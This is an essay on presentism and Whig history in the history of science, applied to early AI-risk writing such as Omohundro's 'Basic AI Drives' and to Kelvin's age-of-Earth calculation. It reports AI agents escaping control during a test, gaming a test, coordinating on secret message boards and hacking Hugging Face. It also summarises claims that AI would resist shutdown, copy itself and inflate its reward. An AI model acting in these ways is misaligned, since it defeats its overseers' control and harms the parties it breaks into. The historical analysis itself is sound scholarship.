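# Presentism in the history of science and in the history of AI safety

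## Presentism, Whig history and the early writing on AI risk

Presentism means letting present knowledge, concepts, values or concerns shape an account of the past. Historians of science have argued over it since 1931, when the English historian Herbert Butterfield attacked it in *The Whig Interpretation of History*, and for much of that time the word has been used as an accusation. Presentism is hard to avoid because a historian of science nearly always knows something that the people being studied did not, such as which theory survived, and cannot forget it.

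Histories of AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing harm, have the same problem. Between about 1993 and 2016, a small number of writers argued that advanced AI could be dangerous, though they had no advanced AI to examine. Readers today have systems much closer to it, and they read the old arguments with knowledge of those systems.

### A chess robot, read in 2026

On 3 March 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a ten-minute talk in Memphis at a workshop on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities about as broad as a person's). In the accompanying paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) claimed that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers took great care. Without that care, it would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's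 safety.

Suppose a robot picks whichever actions are most likely to achieve its goal, and its goal is to play good chess. It cannot play if someone switches it off, so it will act to prevent that. More computers and more energy would help it play, as they would help with almost any goal, and a goal that concerns only chess gives it no reason to avoid taking them from other people.

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks without step-by-step direction, had escaped the company's control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, these agents belonged to a group of about 1,200 that had coordinated on secret message boards.

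Someone who picks up Omohundro's paper after such a summer may well find it prophetic. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman took that view of AI-risk writers in general. His *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026) described a small group of experts who had been saying "insane things about AI" for ten years and had turned out right. Skepticism also persisted after the summer. In October, Arepo's LessWrong post *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (2026) criticized the general form of Omohundro's claim, that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. Arepo placed it among "pre-empirical categorical predictions with a very low success rate" and suspected that its definition was too murky for it to have predicted much. In 2018, a blogger for a research group at Utrecht University had already given a post on the paper a dismissive title, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*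 (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018).

The paper did not change between 2018 and 2026, and some of what the later reader sees in it is really there. Omohundro wrote that a system would try to break into other machines. He also said in his talk, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), that he did not care whether the system used neural nets, theorem provers or something else. He meant the claim to cover any design, so a break-in by a kind of system he had never seen is relevant to it. The claim is also vague. It applies to systems once they become "sufficiently powerful" but gives no date or measure of power, so the harmless chess programs of 2008 did not count against it.

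Other parts of the reaction come from the news. Omohundro said that such a system "will treat any barriers as problems to solve", and a reader who has just heard about agents escaping from a test environment will pause at that sentence. In the talk, though, the barriers are those that designers might put up to keep a system from rewriting its own code. Much of the ten-minute talk is about this self-rewriting, and about how a system would work out an explicit formula for its goals and then guard the formula against change. A reader in 2026 is likely to skim those parts.

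The agents' reported reasons are closest to a different passage in the 2008 talk. According to Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, the agents had found a way to cheat on a test, wrongly assumed that a scorer would check how they had got their answers, and broke into Hugging Face to learn how this scorer worked. The passage in the talk describes a robot that gives up chess and instead increases the number in the register where it counts its wins. Omohundro thought designers could avoid that problem by stating the goal in terms of what they wanted to happen in the world.

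### Four terms

Historians have used the word presentism for many things. An essayist on the history website Bunk complained that they had run several separate campaigns under that name, including efforts to judge the past on its own terms and to stop history from shrinking to the last few decades. Some presentism is harmless. The philosopher of science David Hull, in *In Defense of Presentism* (1979), imagined a historian who uses modern celestial mechanics to date an old document by an eclipse it mentions. The historian relies on present science but makes no false claim about what people knew at the time. Whether presentism is a fault depends on which part of the present the historian uses, and for what purpose.

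Whig history is a variety of presentism that treats history as progress towards the present and sorts people into those who helped and those who hindered it. The Whigs were an English political party, and the original example is a history of England in which Protestants and Whigs advance liberty while their opponents obstruct it. A historian can be present-minded without seeing history as progress or sorting people this way. Chang (2020), in *Presentist History for Pluralist Science*, pointed out that someone looking back from the present may see only a succession of ways of understanding nature, none clearly better than the rest.

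Conceptual anachronism means describing past people or their works using concepts those people did not have. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, discussed an example from the historian Quentin Skinner. The Levellers, a radical movement of the English Revolution, wanted to extend the right to vote. A historian who describes them as arguing for democracy may bring in a modern idea of democracy that includes the welfare state and that no Leveller held. Bouterse distinguished this from causal anachronism, which is believing something about the past that could not have been true at the time. Causal anachronism is always an error, whereas using a borrowed concept is an error only when it leads the historian into a false belief about what people did or could have done.

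Hindsight bias is the tendency to overrate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. Psychologists have measured it in experiments since the 1970s. After a bridge falls, an inspector's old note about a crack looks like an obvious warning, though inspectors may have written the same note about dozens of bridges that still stand. The bias is a matter of psychology more than of historical method, so a historian could avoid every anachronism and still be subject to it.

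### What present knowledge can do in a history

Much of the quarrel over presentism comes from treating it as one thing. Historians can use present knowledge to choose a subject, describe it, explain it, assign credit and pass judgement. Virmajoki (2022) made similar distinctions in *In Defense of Causal Presentism*, drawing partly on Laurent Loison: present interests can motivate the study of the past, present categories can be used to describe it, and present science can be used as the standard for evaluating it. Virmajoki defended a fourth kind of presentism, which traces the causes that led from the past to the science of today.

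No historian can avoid selecting sources from the standpoint of the present. Other people spoke in Memphis in 2008, one of them on the ethics of military robots, but a historian writing in 2026 picks out Omohundro largely because of what happened later. Chang admitted that in his own work he judges from his own present when he decides which forgotten chemistry and physics deserve attention. Such a choice doesn't falsify anything in the chosen text, but it can mislead readers about how typical the text was, because a collection of old warnings that came true doesn't show how many others did not.

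Historians describing past work risk presentism in their choice of words. Darwin wrote of "gemmules", particles that he thought carried inheritance, and Hull called it plainly a mistake to think that he meant what geneticists now mean by "gene". But Hull did not want historians to write in Darwin's vocabulary. They can use the nearest modern term and warn the reader about the differences, or keep the old term and explain it, and the explanation is the same either way. Historians face this choice with the robot that inflates its own win count. AI researchers now call such behaviour reward hacking, but Omohundro called it wireheading, after rats with wires in their pleasure centres that pressed a button and refused food. "Omohundro discussed reward hacking" is a fair sentence if the historian then adds that he thought a well-stated goal would remove the problem.

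Historians often explain why people acted as they did by using knowledge those people lacked. Chang defended this practice, which is called retrospective explanation. The historian Mario Biagioli explained Galileo's conduct as a bid for the patronage of the Medici court, and Chang held that this can be a good explanation whether or not Galileo would have accepted it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled critics at his older lectures who stood up, red in the face, and screamed. A historian might explain their anger partly by the gap between the AI of the time and what he described, which is much easier to judge now. But the historian cannot attribute the anger to a refusal to face evidence that did not yet exist.

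Crediting someone with a discovery requires deciding what counts as the same discovery. A plaque on Mill Hill Chapel in Leeds calls the eighteenth-century minister and chemist Joseph Priestley the discoverer of oxygen. Priestley made the gas before his French rival Lavoisier, but he called it "dephlogisticated air" and understood it through a theory that chemists later gave up. Chang considered the plaque Whiggish but useful, because it counters what he called triumphalism, the habit of siding with whoever won the argument. Lavoisier won and tends to get all the credit. A similar question arises with Omohundro, who described machines breaking into other machines and gave a particular explanation of why they would. Someone who credits him with foreseeing the events of 2026 has to decide whether it is enough that the behaviour matches or whether his explanation has to match too.

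The old complaint against presentism has most force when historians judge past scientists. Hull quoted the historian Stephen Brush on early historians of science who judged every scientist by how much he had contributed to modern theories. Yet a historian needs later knowledge to find out whether a prediction came true. Whether the author had good reasons for the prediction is a separate question, because people are sometimes right for poor reasons, and only evidence available at the time of writing counts towards answering it.

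From here on, this report treats the five uses separately, because an argument that excuses one often doesn't excuse another. For example, everyone selects material according to present interests, but that doesn't justify faulting a writer in 2001 for not knowing what happened in 2012.

### Six early texts

Later writers on AI risk keep returning to these six works, which is itself selection by present interest:

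- 1993: Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, predicted in "The Coming Technological Singularity" that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.
- 2001: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, set out in *Creating Friendly AI* how one might design a self-improving AI that stays benevolent.
- 2003: Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, imagined in "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclip factories because paperclips are its goal.
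- 2008: Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that nearly all sufficiently powerful systems would come to protect themselves and gather resources.
- 2014: Bostrom brought these arguments to a general readership in his book *Superintelligence*.
- 2016: Dario Amodei and five colleagues, most of them working on machine learning, recast the worry as five practical research problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

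### What the authors could have known

The AI systems of 2026 rest on a few techniques, some of them older than all six texts.

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by numerical weights. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It starts with random weights. Then, millions of times, it runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The idea of neural networks goes back to the 1940s, and backpropagation, the usual method of working out the shifts, became widely known in 1986, before any of the six texts appeared.

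Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, so that later layers can build on patterns that earlier ones have picked out. In a network that recognises photographs, early layers may respond to edges and later ones to whole faces. Researchers were training networks with several layers in the 1980s, but the approach took over the field only after 2012, when a deep network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Vinge and Yudkowsky wrote well before this, as did Bostrom in 2003. Omohundro could have read the first papers of the revival, which began around 2006, but he would have had little reason to expect the approach to succeed. Bostrom saw the start of the boom while finishing his book, and Amodei's group worked in the middle of it.

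Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to favor actions that earn higher rewards. A chess program, for example, might receive one point for a win. By the early 1990s a backgammon program had learned to play at close to expert level this way, so all the authors could have known the method. Combining it with deep networks drew wide attention only in 2013, when the company DeepMind trained a program to play Atari video games.

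A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. After "the cat sat on the", "mat" should get a high probability and "of" a very low one. The American mathematician Claude Shannon described simple models like this in 1948. The large language models of the 2020s are deep networks. Developers first train them to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text, then train them further, partly by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and complete tasks. To make an agent, developers add a program that runs the model's output as computer commands and feeds the results back to the model. Most of these models use a network design called the transformer, which dates from 2017, a year after the last text on the list. No writer on the list could have described such a system at the time of writing.

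People disagree about how much that matters. Omohundro meant his argument to apply to AI systems however they were built. Amanda Gefter took nearly the opposite view in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, published in Quanta Magazine in 2026, three months before the break-in at Hugging Face. She wrote that stories about AI that develops a will to survive and seizes resources reveal more about the people who tell them than about language models.

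## Butterfield's critique of 1931 and how historians of science took it up

In *The Whig Interpretation of History*, Herbert Butterfield (1931) warned that a historian who claims to have found a "root" or an "anticipation" of the present in an old text may only have found a misleading analogy. Its author faced different problems, and words that look familiar had other connotations then. The warning applies to anyone who calls Omohundro's 2008 paper an anticipation of the break-in at Hugging Face.

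Butterfield was about thirty when he wrote his critique. He was a Cambridge historian and Methodist lay preacher who had grown up in a Yorkshire mill village. Other historians had already been attacking Whig histories of England for forty years, according to Nick Jardine's *Whigs and Stories* (2003), a study of how people read and used Butterfield's book. They objected, for example, to treating Magna Carta as the source of modern liberties.

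Butterfield's contribution was to treat the fault as "an unexamined habit of mind that any historian may fall into", whatever the historian's politics. He had noticed that some of the men who opposed votes for women to the end saw the opponents of the 1832 Reform Act only as corrupt defenders of abuses. Party loyalty can't explain this, since these men had resisted reform themselves.

### From abridgement to verdicts

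Butterfield started with the problem of length. A historian working on one small subject soon forgets that it was supposed to matter to the present, and may become absorbed in a detail like Marie Antoinette's earring. A historian covering several centuries in one volume has to leave out most of what the specialists know, and needs a rule for deciding what to keep. The most convenient rule is to keep whatever is important from the present point of view, because it gets rid of everything that seems to have led nowhere.

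Butterfield objected that it also removes the main lesson of history. He thought the only safe causal claim was that the whole of the past had produced the whole of the present. Any single change came out of a tangle of motives and accidents, which a reader can see only in a detailed account. Specialists can't easily correct the story later, because when they find something that doesn't fit, the next survey writer patches it into the old version.

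Butterfield suggested another rule, which was to keep what had mattered to the age itself or had been influential at the time. This works well enough for describing an age but is less help with a history of change, because being influential means having effects, and historians still have to decide which effects are worth following. A reviewer of C. T. McIntire's biography of Butterfield in the London Review of Books thought Butterfield had never made clear whether Whig history was one bad way of writing a survey or a feature of all surveys.

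Historians who select material by reference to the present also sort people into sides. If they study the sixteenth century with modern liberty in mind, they will see Protestants as fighting for the future and Catholics as fighting for the past before they have studied either group closely. Research then tends to confirm this picture, because a historian who searches Martin Luther's writings for modern ideas can collect a hundred quotations that sound modern, each separated from the dispute it belonged to. Butterfield called this arguing in a circle. He preferred to see the two parties as disagreeing about what the next step should be, and the modern world as a result of their conflict that neither had wanted.

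The habit also changes the questions historians ask. Historians who start by asking how religious liberty arose end up asking whom to thank for it, so they look for founders. Butterfield thought a historian of the sixteenth century should first ask why people then were so given to persecution, and he doubted that a historian who couldn't answer that was competent to explain how liberty came about. He also pointed out that historians themselves draw the line from Luther through the Whigs to modern freedom. They can easily forget that they drew it and mistake it for a chain of causes. Because the line connects only great names, it leaves out the German princes, though Luther might have got nowhere if his movement had not suited their ambitions.

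Butterfield wanted historians to study "mediations", meaning all the intermediate events, many of them accidental, that turned one state of affairs into another. First Things' *Whig History at Eighty* gives a similar example from America, where religious freedom owed less to champions such as Roger Williams and William Penn than to local circumstances that made toleration useful before anyone had made it a principle.

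This part of the argument applies even to a historian who has no heroes and no belief in progress, because a resemblance between an old text and a later event is no evidence that one led to the other. Omohundro's paper resembles some of what happened in 2026. To find out whether it influenced the people who built or tested the systems involved, a historian would have to trace who read it and what they did as a result.

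Butterfield's last objection was to passing moral judgement on the dead. His main example was the Victorian historian Lord Acton, who wanted historians to let no man and no cause escape "the undying penalty which history has the power to inflict on wrong", and who advised severity in doubtful cases. Butterfield replied that historians have the equipment of a detective and keep mistaking it for that of a judge. For example, Mary Tudor burned heretics, while Catherine de' Medici in France tried for a time to secure toleration. But Mary may have been sincere in her faith and Catherine merely indifferent to hers, and skill in weighing documents doesn't qualify anyone to decide which of them was the better woman. Historians can explain why each acted as she did, and Butterfield regarded such an explanation as neither a condemnation nor an excuse.

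He also had religious reasons for this. According to the account in First Things, he believed that only God could pass final judgement, and that historians who tried to do so were claiming knowledge they could not have.

The link between Whig history and moral judgement is the weakest part of Butterfield's argument, as he half admitted. He called moral judgement a natural result of the Whig historian's habits of mind but said that the method did not strictly require it. A historian can choose material by present interest and still decline to judge anybody. Butterfield also failed to exclude judgement entirely. He allowed historians to call one man a coward and another a fanatic because he reasoned that such statements describe character, but "coward" also passes judgement.

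### What Butterfield did not say

Later historians used Butterfield to support causes that were not quite his own. He doubted that people had improved morally, but Jardine found that he never questioned progress in science, technology or constitutional government. He objected to histories that present progress as a straight line. One reason he gave for including the losers was that nobody can explain how progress happened without looking at the mistakes and dead ends. A historian can accept all of this and still think that modern astronomy is better than Ptolemy's.

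Butterfield did not ask historians to get rid of their prejudices. He wrote that a historian "can never entirely abstract himself from his own age", and that assumptions do no harm as long as the historian recognizes them as assumptions. They do harm when the historian arranges the past around them without noticing and then presents the result as a lesson of history. He even thought partisanship useful, because it can awaken a historian's sympathy for people whom everyone else has dismissed. Bouterse reads the book more strictly, as a demand that historians leave the present behind completely. Some of its loftier sentences do suggest this, such as the one about "making the past our present". But in the same chapter Butterfield concedes that historians can never fully escape their own age, and this can't be dismissed as a slip, since much of his argument about conscious assumptions depends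 on it.

Butterfield wrote very little about conceptual anachronism. Jardine called it "conspicuous by its absence" from the faults listed in the book. In Butterfield's other writings, Jardine found only one clear case, an objection to historians who had called some supporters of George III "Civil Servants". Even there, Butterfield's real complaint was that the label made the king's opponents seem to have been in the wrong.

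Jardine's claim needs a small correction. Butterfield's warning about "different connotations" comes close to the later worry about concepts, and his book mentions anachronism once, as the simplest of the errors that come from keeping an eye on the present. Bouterse also sees a kind of anachronism in the error Butterfield attributed to Whig historians of the British constitution. They imagined that it had survived past upheavals intact, when in fact the upheavals had made it what it was, and they thought they could see its outline before it existed. But this is a mistake about what existed at the time, and a historian could make it without using any modern terms.

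### The wartime book and Carr's accusation

In 1944 Butterfield published *The Englishman and His History*, in which he praised the Whigs for teaching the English to reconcile continuity with change. In 1961 the historian E. H. Carr accused him of a "reversal of outlook" since the 1931 book. Butterfield, once a critic of national complacency, had become a patriot during the war, and Carr used the case to argue that historians' work reflects the society around them. Carr also made fun of the 1931 book for naming only one Whig, the politician Charles James Fox, who was not a historian, and only one historian, Acton, who was not a Whig.

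Butterfield replied that he had written the passages Carr quoted long before the book came out. If that is true, it weakens Carr's explanation, because the war can't have caused opinions that Butterfield already held. But the contradiction remains, and is arguably worse, because the two opinions are then closer together in time. The reviewer in the London Review of Books quoted similar remarks from Butterfield's other work. In a book of 1939 Butterfield wrote that liberty came to the world from English traditions, and in lectures of 1952 he called the story of liberty the basic theme of English history.

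Butterfield's former student J. G. A. Pocock gave the puzzle a mock-German name, "das Herbert Butterfieldproblem", and scholars have proposed several solutions. Jardine noticed that in the 1944 book Butterfield praised what the Whig interpretation did for English politics but still thought poorly of what it did for the study of history. On this view, he changed his mind about the uses of Whig history but not about its faults as a method. Keith Sewell, who wrote a study of Butterfield's thought, reached a similar conclusion, that the book defends the Whig story as useful but not as true.

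Haughton (2025), in *Dispelling ‘das Herbert Butterfieldproblem’*, argues that there was hardly any contradiction. He thinks the 1931 book already contains a theory of progress, according to which good things emerge from the clash of opposing parties and so belong to none of them. He quotes a passage in which sixteenth-century Protestants and Catholics come back to life, look at the modern world and deplore it together. Butterfield nevertheless thought the modern world's liberty was something to be grateful for. Haughton sees the wartime book as a simplified, patriotic version of the same idea.

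In the last chapter of *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), Butterfield described constitutional government and religious liberty as a joint achievement, with "whig and tory assisting in spite of themselves". His Tory colleague Charles Smyth told him that the book would disappoint anyone hoping for a Tory history and was really an appeal from the old Whigs to the new. According to *First Things*, Butterfield agreed.

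Haughton goes further and says that for Butterfield the details of the past hint at the direction in which progress moves. That is hard to reconcile with the second chapter, where Butterfield treats progress as an idea the historian brings to the past. He wrote that we may believe in progress and use the belief to interpret the past, but that history's own contribution is a sense of how crooked the ways of progress are.

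Carr was right that Butterfield's position had changed, even if he overstated the change. In his 1931 preface, Butterfield had described Whig history as producing "the ratification if not the glorification of the present". He came very near to that himself in his wartime book when he thanked the Whigs for a living national tradition, even if he also gave the Tories some of the credit.

### Butterfield among the scientists

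Butterfield also tried to apply his ideas to the history of science, and Poskett's *Science in History* (2018) describes how this began. In 1936 a group of Cambridge scientists led by the biochemist Joseph Needham set up a History of Science Committee and organised public lectures, some by physicists such as Ernest Rutherford. Butterfield went to some of them and disliked them because he thought the speakers put old science "in too modern a context". When Needham left on a mission to China in 1942, Butterfield took over the committee and brought in more people from the humanities. He later complained that the history of science, as it stood, went from the discoveries of one great genius to those of another.

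Butterfield's own choices were not always much of an improvement. In 1944 he published a lecture that the philosopher C. D. Broad had given for the committee at his invitation, on the change from ancient to modern ideas of nature. Broad began by warning against judging the older philosophy out of context but then, as Poskett puts it, marked the homework of past thinkers. He called Galileo a genius and praised Descartes as the first to state the law of inertia fully and correctly. He left out the social setting of science, which Needham and other Marxist scientists considered essential. So the scientists on the old committee were in some ways less Whiggish than Broad.

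Butterfield's own survey, *The Origins of Modern Science*, appeared in 1949. In its best-known sentence, he wrote that the Scientific Revolution "outshines everything since the rise of Christianity". This is weak evidence that he broke his own rule, though critics have taken it as proof. He had never objected to calling a change important or even splendid, and Poskett notes that Butterfield wanted a proper account of how progress had come about.

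The book's coverage is a more serious problem. Butterfield promised to attend to mistakes, blind alleys and social conditions, but Jardine found that he kept mostly to the traditional list of great discoverers and said little about the world they worked in. By the standard Butterfield set in 1931, this is a failure. He had also said then that this would happen to anyone who tried to tell a very long story in a short book, and this one covers five centuries.

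### How "Whiggish" became a reproach

Butterfield's 1931 book made him famous. G. R. Elton recalled in *Herbert Butterfield and the Study of History* (1984) that schoolmasters, pupils and students read him avidly, and university teachers less regularly. But general historians were slow to adopt his wider use of the word "Whig". Jardine looked through some twenty recent works on historical writing, along with runs of several journals, and found only a handful of examples. He explained that "Whig history" already meant a particular story about the English constitution, and that historians already had the words "anachronistic" and "present-minded" for the general fault. Early reviewers had also complained that Tory and Catholic historians did the same thing, so there was little reason to name it after the Whigs.

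Adrian Wilson and T. G. Ashplant had a different impression. They wrote in 1988 that the British historical profession had accepted Butterfield's terminology so fully that everyone was supposed to know what "whig history" meant and nobody wanted to write it. Jardine called his own search superficial, and a term rare in journals can still be common in seminars. The dictionary evidence is inconclusive. According to the London Review of Books, the *Oxford English Dictionary* gave "Whig historian" a separate entry only in the 1980s, with a 1975 quotation warning of "Whiggish perspectives" in labour history and women's history.

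The earliest use of Butterfield's term that Jardine could find among historians of science dates from 1961, thirty years after the book. At a conference in Oxford that July, the American historian Henry Guerlac argued that the history of science should become part of the general history of culture and society. Peter Laslett, a historian of English society, commented on his paper and went much further. He doubted that science had existed in the seventeenth century as an activity in its own right. In his view, people then studied nature in the course of other activities, and historians had created a subject by picking out whatever later proved correct and calling it "anticipatory". Laslett called this reading history backwards, and identified it with the Whig interpretation.

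Guerlac granted that writing "retrospective or 'Whig' history" was dangerous, but he thought historians of science had a right to be especially curious about the parts of early thought that prepared the way for modern science. This is a reasonable defence of how historians choose their subjects, but it doesn't answer Laslett, who was asking whether the thing they had chosen had existed at all. A historian may study seventeenth-century work on falling bodies because physics later grew out of it, and still be wrong to describe the people who did it as members of a scientific profession.

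In 1968 Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher known for his account of scientific revolutions, turned the worry into a working rule. Historians should set aside the science they know "insofar as possible" and learn the science of a period from its own textbooks and journals. He added that nobody could do this completely, and that nobody could write history if they did. Kuhn himself, for example, had found Aristotle's physics absurd until he realised that Aristotle used "motion" to mean far more than a change of place, including an acorn's growth into an oak and a sick man's recovery. A reader who assumes Newton's idea of motion will see mistakes where Aristotle was writing about something else.

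Kuhn's rule is narrower than Butterfield's advice, and in one way more demanding. Butterfield wanted historians to stop sorting people by their usefulness to the present, whereas Kuhn wanted them to stop thinking with present theories, at least while reading old ones. A historian could follow either without following the other. Hull later attacked Kuhn's rule, arguing that historians need present science for many of their tasks.

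In 1974 the physicist and historian Stephen Brush asked in the journal *Science*, half in jest, whether the history of science should be rated X. The new historians were describing scientists who ignored awkward data and argued from philosophical conviction, and science teachers might not want their students to read about such behavior. The older histories, which told a story of progress, had been much easier to use in a classroom. Jardine found that by about this time historians of science were routinely calling such histories "Whiggish", and often "triumphalist" or "hagiographic" as well.

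Jardine connected this with the history of science becoming a separate academic discipline in the 1960s and 1970s, when its members wanted some distance from the teaching and promotion of science. Between the wars, teachers and popular writers had produced many grand stories of discovery running from the Renaissance, or even ancient Greece, to the modern laboratory. Professional historians rejected these stories much as an earlier generation had rejected the constitutional histories that accompanied the teaching of law.

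This explanation fits Brush's article well, and it fits Butterfield's takeover of the Cambridge committee, though that came two decades earlier. It does not imply that scientists wrote Whig history and historians corrected them, and Needham and Broad are counterexamples to that claim. Jardine's account is also about motives, and an argument may be sound even if a profession has a selfish interest in making it.

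His more important finding is that by the 1970s and 1980s historians had come to object mainly to the way the old stories translated past ideas into modern terms. They objected to Aristotle's "biology", Descartes's "epistemology" and the "Riemannian geometry" of Girolamo Saccheri. Saccheri was an Italian Jesuit who tried in 1733 to prove Euclid's parallel postulate by assuming it false and deriving a contradiction. Along the way he proved results that now belong to non-Euclidean geometry. He thought he had vindicated Euclid, so a historian who credits him with the new geometry is crediting him with something he believed he had refuted.

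That objection is a good one, but others like it are weaker. Jardine also lists medieval "bubonic plague" among the expressions that critics attacked. No medieval doctor had the modern concept of the disease, yet a historian who wants to explain why so many people died would be foolish not to use it. Elsewhere in the paper he argues that a complete ban on later knowledge would make most historical work impossible. Historians could no longer start from a time before a science existed and explain how it arose. In his view, the critics had reduced serious questions about the arrangement of history to "quibbles about the proper uses of individual words". This dissatisfaction led him to his own rule for telling harmful anachronisms from harmless ones.

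Meanwhile, the accusation grew vaguer as more people used it. Bouterse collected examples from later book reviews, where "Whig" could mean reading a scientist's early work through his later work, treating failed projects as mere digressions, or blaming failure on ignorance. The Critic's *Herbert Butterfield a prophet for our age* reports that Cambridge undergraduates used "whig!" as a trump card in their essays. In 2018–19 the history faculty dropped Butterfield's book from its course on historical argument.

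### How a question selects its sources

A historian could avoid every modern word and still produce the kind of story Butterfield complained about by studying only Copernicus, Galileo and Newton. In 1993 the historian James Secord described a similar problem among specialists, who had spent years demolishing the heroic stories of science but still organised much of their own work around them. Jardine agreed, and noted that even the most revisionist historians tended to concentrate on the famous names and disciplines.

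Butterfield thought detailed research was the cure for the Whig fallacies, and said in his preface that all history was liable to them "unless it be historical research". Wilson and Ashplant argued in 1988 that research is liable to them as well. The relics that survive from the past, such as letters, account books and buildings, become evidence only when a historian uses them to answer a question, and historians frame their questions in present-day categories. The question then determines which relics they look at and which parts of them they notice. Because the chosen evidence does answer the question, the finished account looks well supported, and the historian cannot see from it that a different question would have brought out other material.

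Present concerns can open up sources as well as close them off. The Bodleian Library in Oxford, for instance, has a large collection of handbills and flysheets, which the collection's founder assembled as a record of kinds of printing. Social historians now read them for their content. People used to say that no sources existed for the history of women or of labour, until historians who cared about those subjects found some.

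On this account, a historian who quotes accurately and avoids modern terms can still be misled by a badly chosen question. Someone who searches the Memphis papers for a forecast of AI break-ins will find Omohundro and quote him correctly. The speaker on military robots becomes important only if the historian asks what people at that workshop thought was dangerous about AI.

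## Hull, Mayr and Weinberg on judging past science by present knowledge

Kuhn advised historians to set aside present science as far as they could. Hull thought this advice conflated finding out what happened with communicating it to readers, and argued that historians need present knowledge for both. All their evidence exists in the present, and they can only interpret it with the methods they have. Their readers live in the present too. A history of Greek science written in classical Greek would avoid every anachronism. Hull compared it to a joke in Lewis Carroll in which people give up on a life-size map and use the country itself.

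### Meanings, reasoning and facts

Hull considered three things from the present that a historian might apply to the past, beginning with the meanings of words. People often say that Darwin had a "blending" theory of inheritance, unlike modern theories in which inheritance comes in separate units. Hull called this hopelessly misleading, because Darwin's gemmules were separate particles too. Darwin thought traits tended to blend because varying numbers and kinds of gemmules contributed to each one. The clearest way to explain this is with the modern distinction between genotype (what an organism inherits) and phenotype (the traits it shows), though Darwin had neither word. Readers who come across a passage where Darwin mentions three-to-one ratios will probably think he had stumbled on Mendel's laws, and a historian who knows modern genetics can warn them that he hadn't.

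Standards of reasoning also change. Aristotle's logic applied only to things that exist, so it couldn't apply to a void, which is the absence of everything. Hull thought this explained some oddities in Aristotle's laws of motion, which would baffle a modern reader if the historian didn't comment on them. Historians also can't exchange their own standards for those of the people they study. No historian today would cite Scripture to settle a point about the reception of Darwin, yet Darwin's contemporaries were arguing about whether to explain nature without Scripture, among other things. Hull thought historians who reason without Scripture have already taken a side in that argument and may as well admit it.

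Hull had less patience with later historians who scolded Darwin for sloppy method. Darwin could respond to his contemporaries' criticism by improving his work or defending it, but twentieth-century criticism came too late for him to do either. Hull suspected that its real target was modern evolutionary theory.

Hull's last topic was knowledge of the world. Aristotle dissected many of the animals he described and was generally a good observer. Hull said that where a description is badly wrong, the historian may suspect that Aristotle was repeating someone else's report. Only a historian who knows the animal's real anatomy can suspect this. The suspicion could be mistaken, since Aristotle might also have dissected an unusual specimen or misremembered what he saw.

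Hull then imagined finding a remark by Darwin that snow is black. Any historian would look for an explanation, because snow was as white in Darwin's day as it is now, and Darwin could see that it was. Darwin also believed, falsely, that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during life, but this doesn't surprise historians because most people believed it then and the evidence seemed to support it. So a false belief is puzzling when the person had good evidence against it, not merely because it is false.

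Hull still considered some presentism a fault. He thought historians shouldn't assume that people in the past saw the world as we do, or condemn them for not knowing what nobody knew at the time. He reported that readers of his paper commonly told him either that no historian had ever accepted the rules he was attacking or that every right-thinking historian did.

### Kelvin's age of the Earth

Hull found a real example in the geophysicist Edward Bullard's review of a history of Lord Kelvin's attempt to calculate the age of the Earth. Bullard thought the book careful but felt "a little deprived", because its author never said that anything was right or wrong. He complained that readers would not learn that Kelvin's choice of starting temperature mattered very little. Nor would they guess that his assumption that there was no convection (the transport of heat by moving material) inside the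 Earth was crucial, or that his critics had good grounds for attacking it. Hull shared Bullard's complaint.

Bullard's claims can be checked against the calculation itself, which Kelvin published under his original name as Thomson, in *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862). The ground gets warmer with depth, by roughly 1 °F for every 50 feet, so heat must be flowing out. Kelvin supposed that the Earth had begun as solid rock at a single high temperature, and that its surface had then cooled quickly and stayed cool. After that, heat could escape only by conduction through motionless rock. The cooled layer thickens more and more slowly, because heat takes four times as long to travel twice as far. As the layer thickens, the same drop in temperature spreads over a greater depth, and the rise in temperature per foot gets smaller. At the surface, it is

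G = V / √(πκt)

where G is the rise in temperature per foot, V is how much hotter than the surface the rock was at the start, κ is the rate at which heat spreads through rock, and t is the time since cooling began. Solving for the time gives

t = V² / (πκG²)

Kelvin took V as 7,000 °F, κ as 400 square feet a year from measurements near Edinburgh, and G as 1/50 °F per foot. V divided by G is 350,000 feet. Squaring that gives 122.5 billion, and dividing by 400π (about 1,257) gives roughly 97 million years. Kelvin's own figure was 98 million. He knew little about how rock behaves at high temperatures, so he allowed a range from 20 million to 400 million. Geologists now put the Earth's age at about 4.5 billion years.

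The formula also shows how much depends on the starting temperature, if the other values stay the same:

| Starting temperature above the surface | Age of the Earth |
|---|---|
| 2,700 °F (1,500 °C, the figure Bullard mentioned) | 15 million years |
| 7,000 °F (Kelvin's main figure in 1862) | 97 million years |
| 10,000 °F (which Kelvin called extremely high) | 199 million years |
| 47,600 °F (what the modern age would require) | 4.5 billion years |

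Bullard was wrong if he meant that the starting temperature hardly affects Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age. Doubling the temperature quadruples the estimate. But he was right that no reasonable temperature would have corrected it, because the rock would have had to start out more than four times as hot as the surface of the sun.

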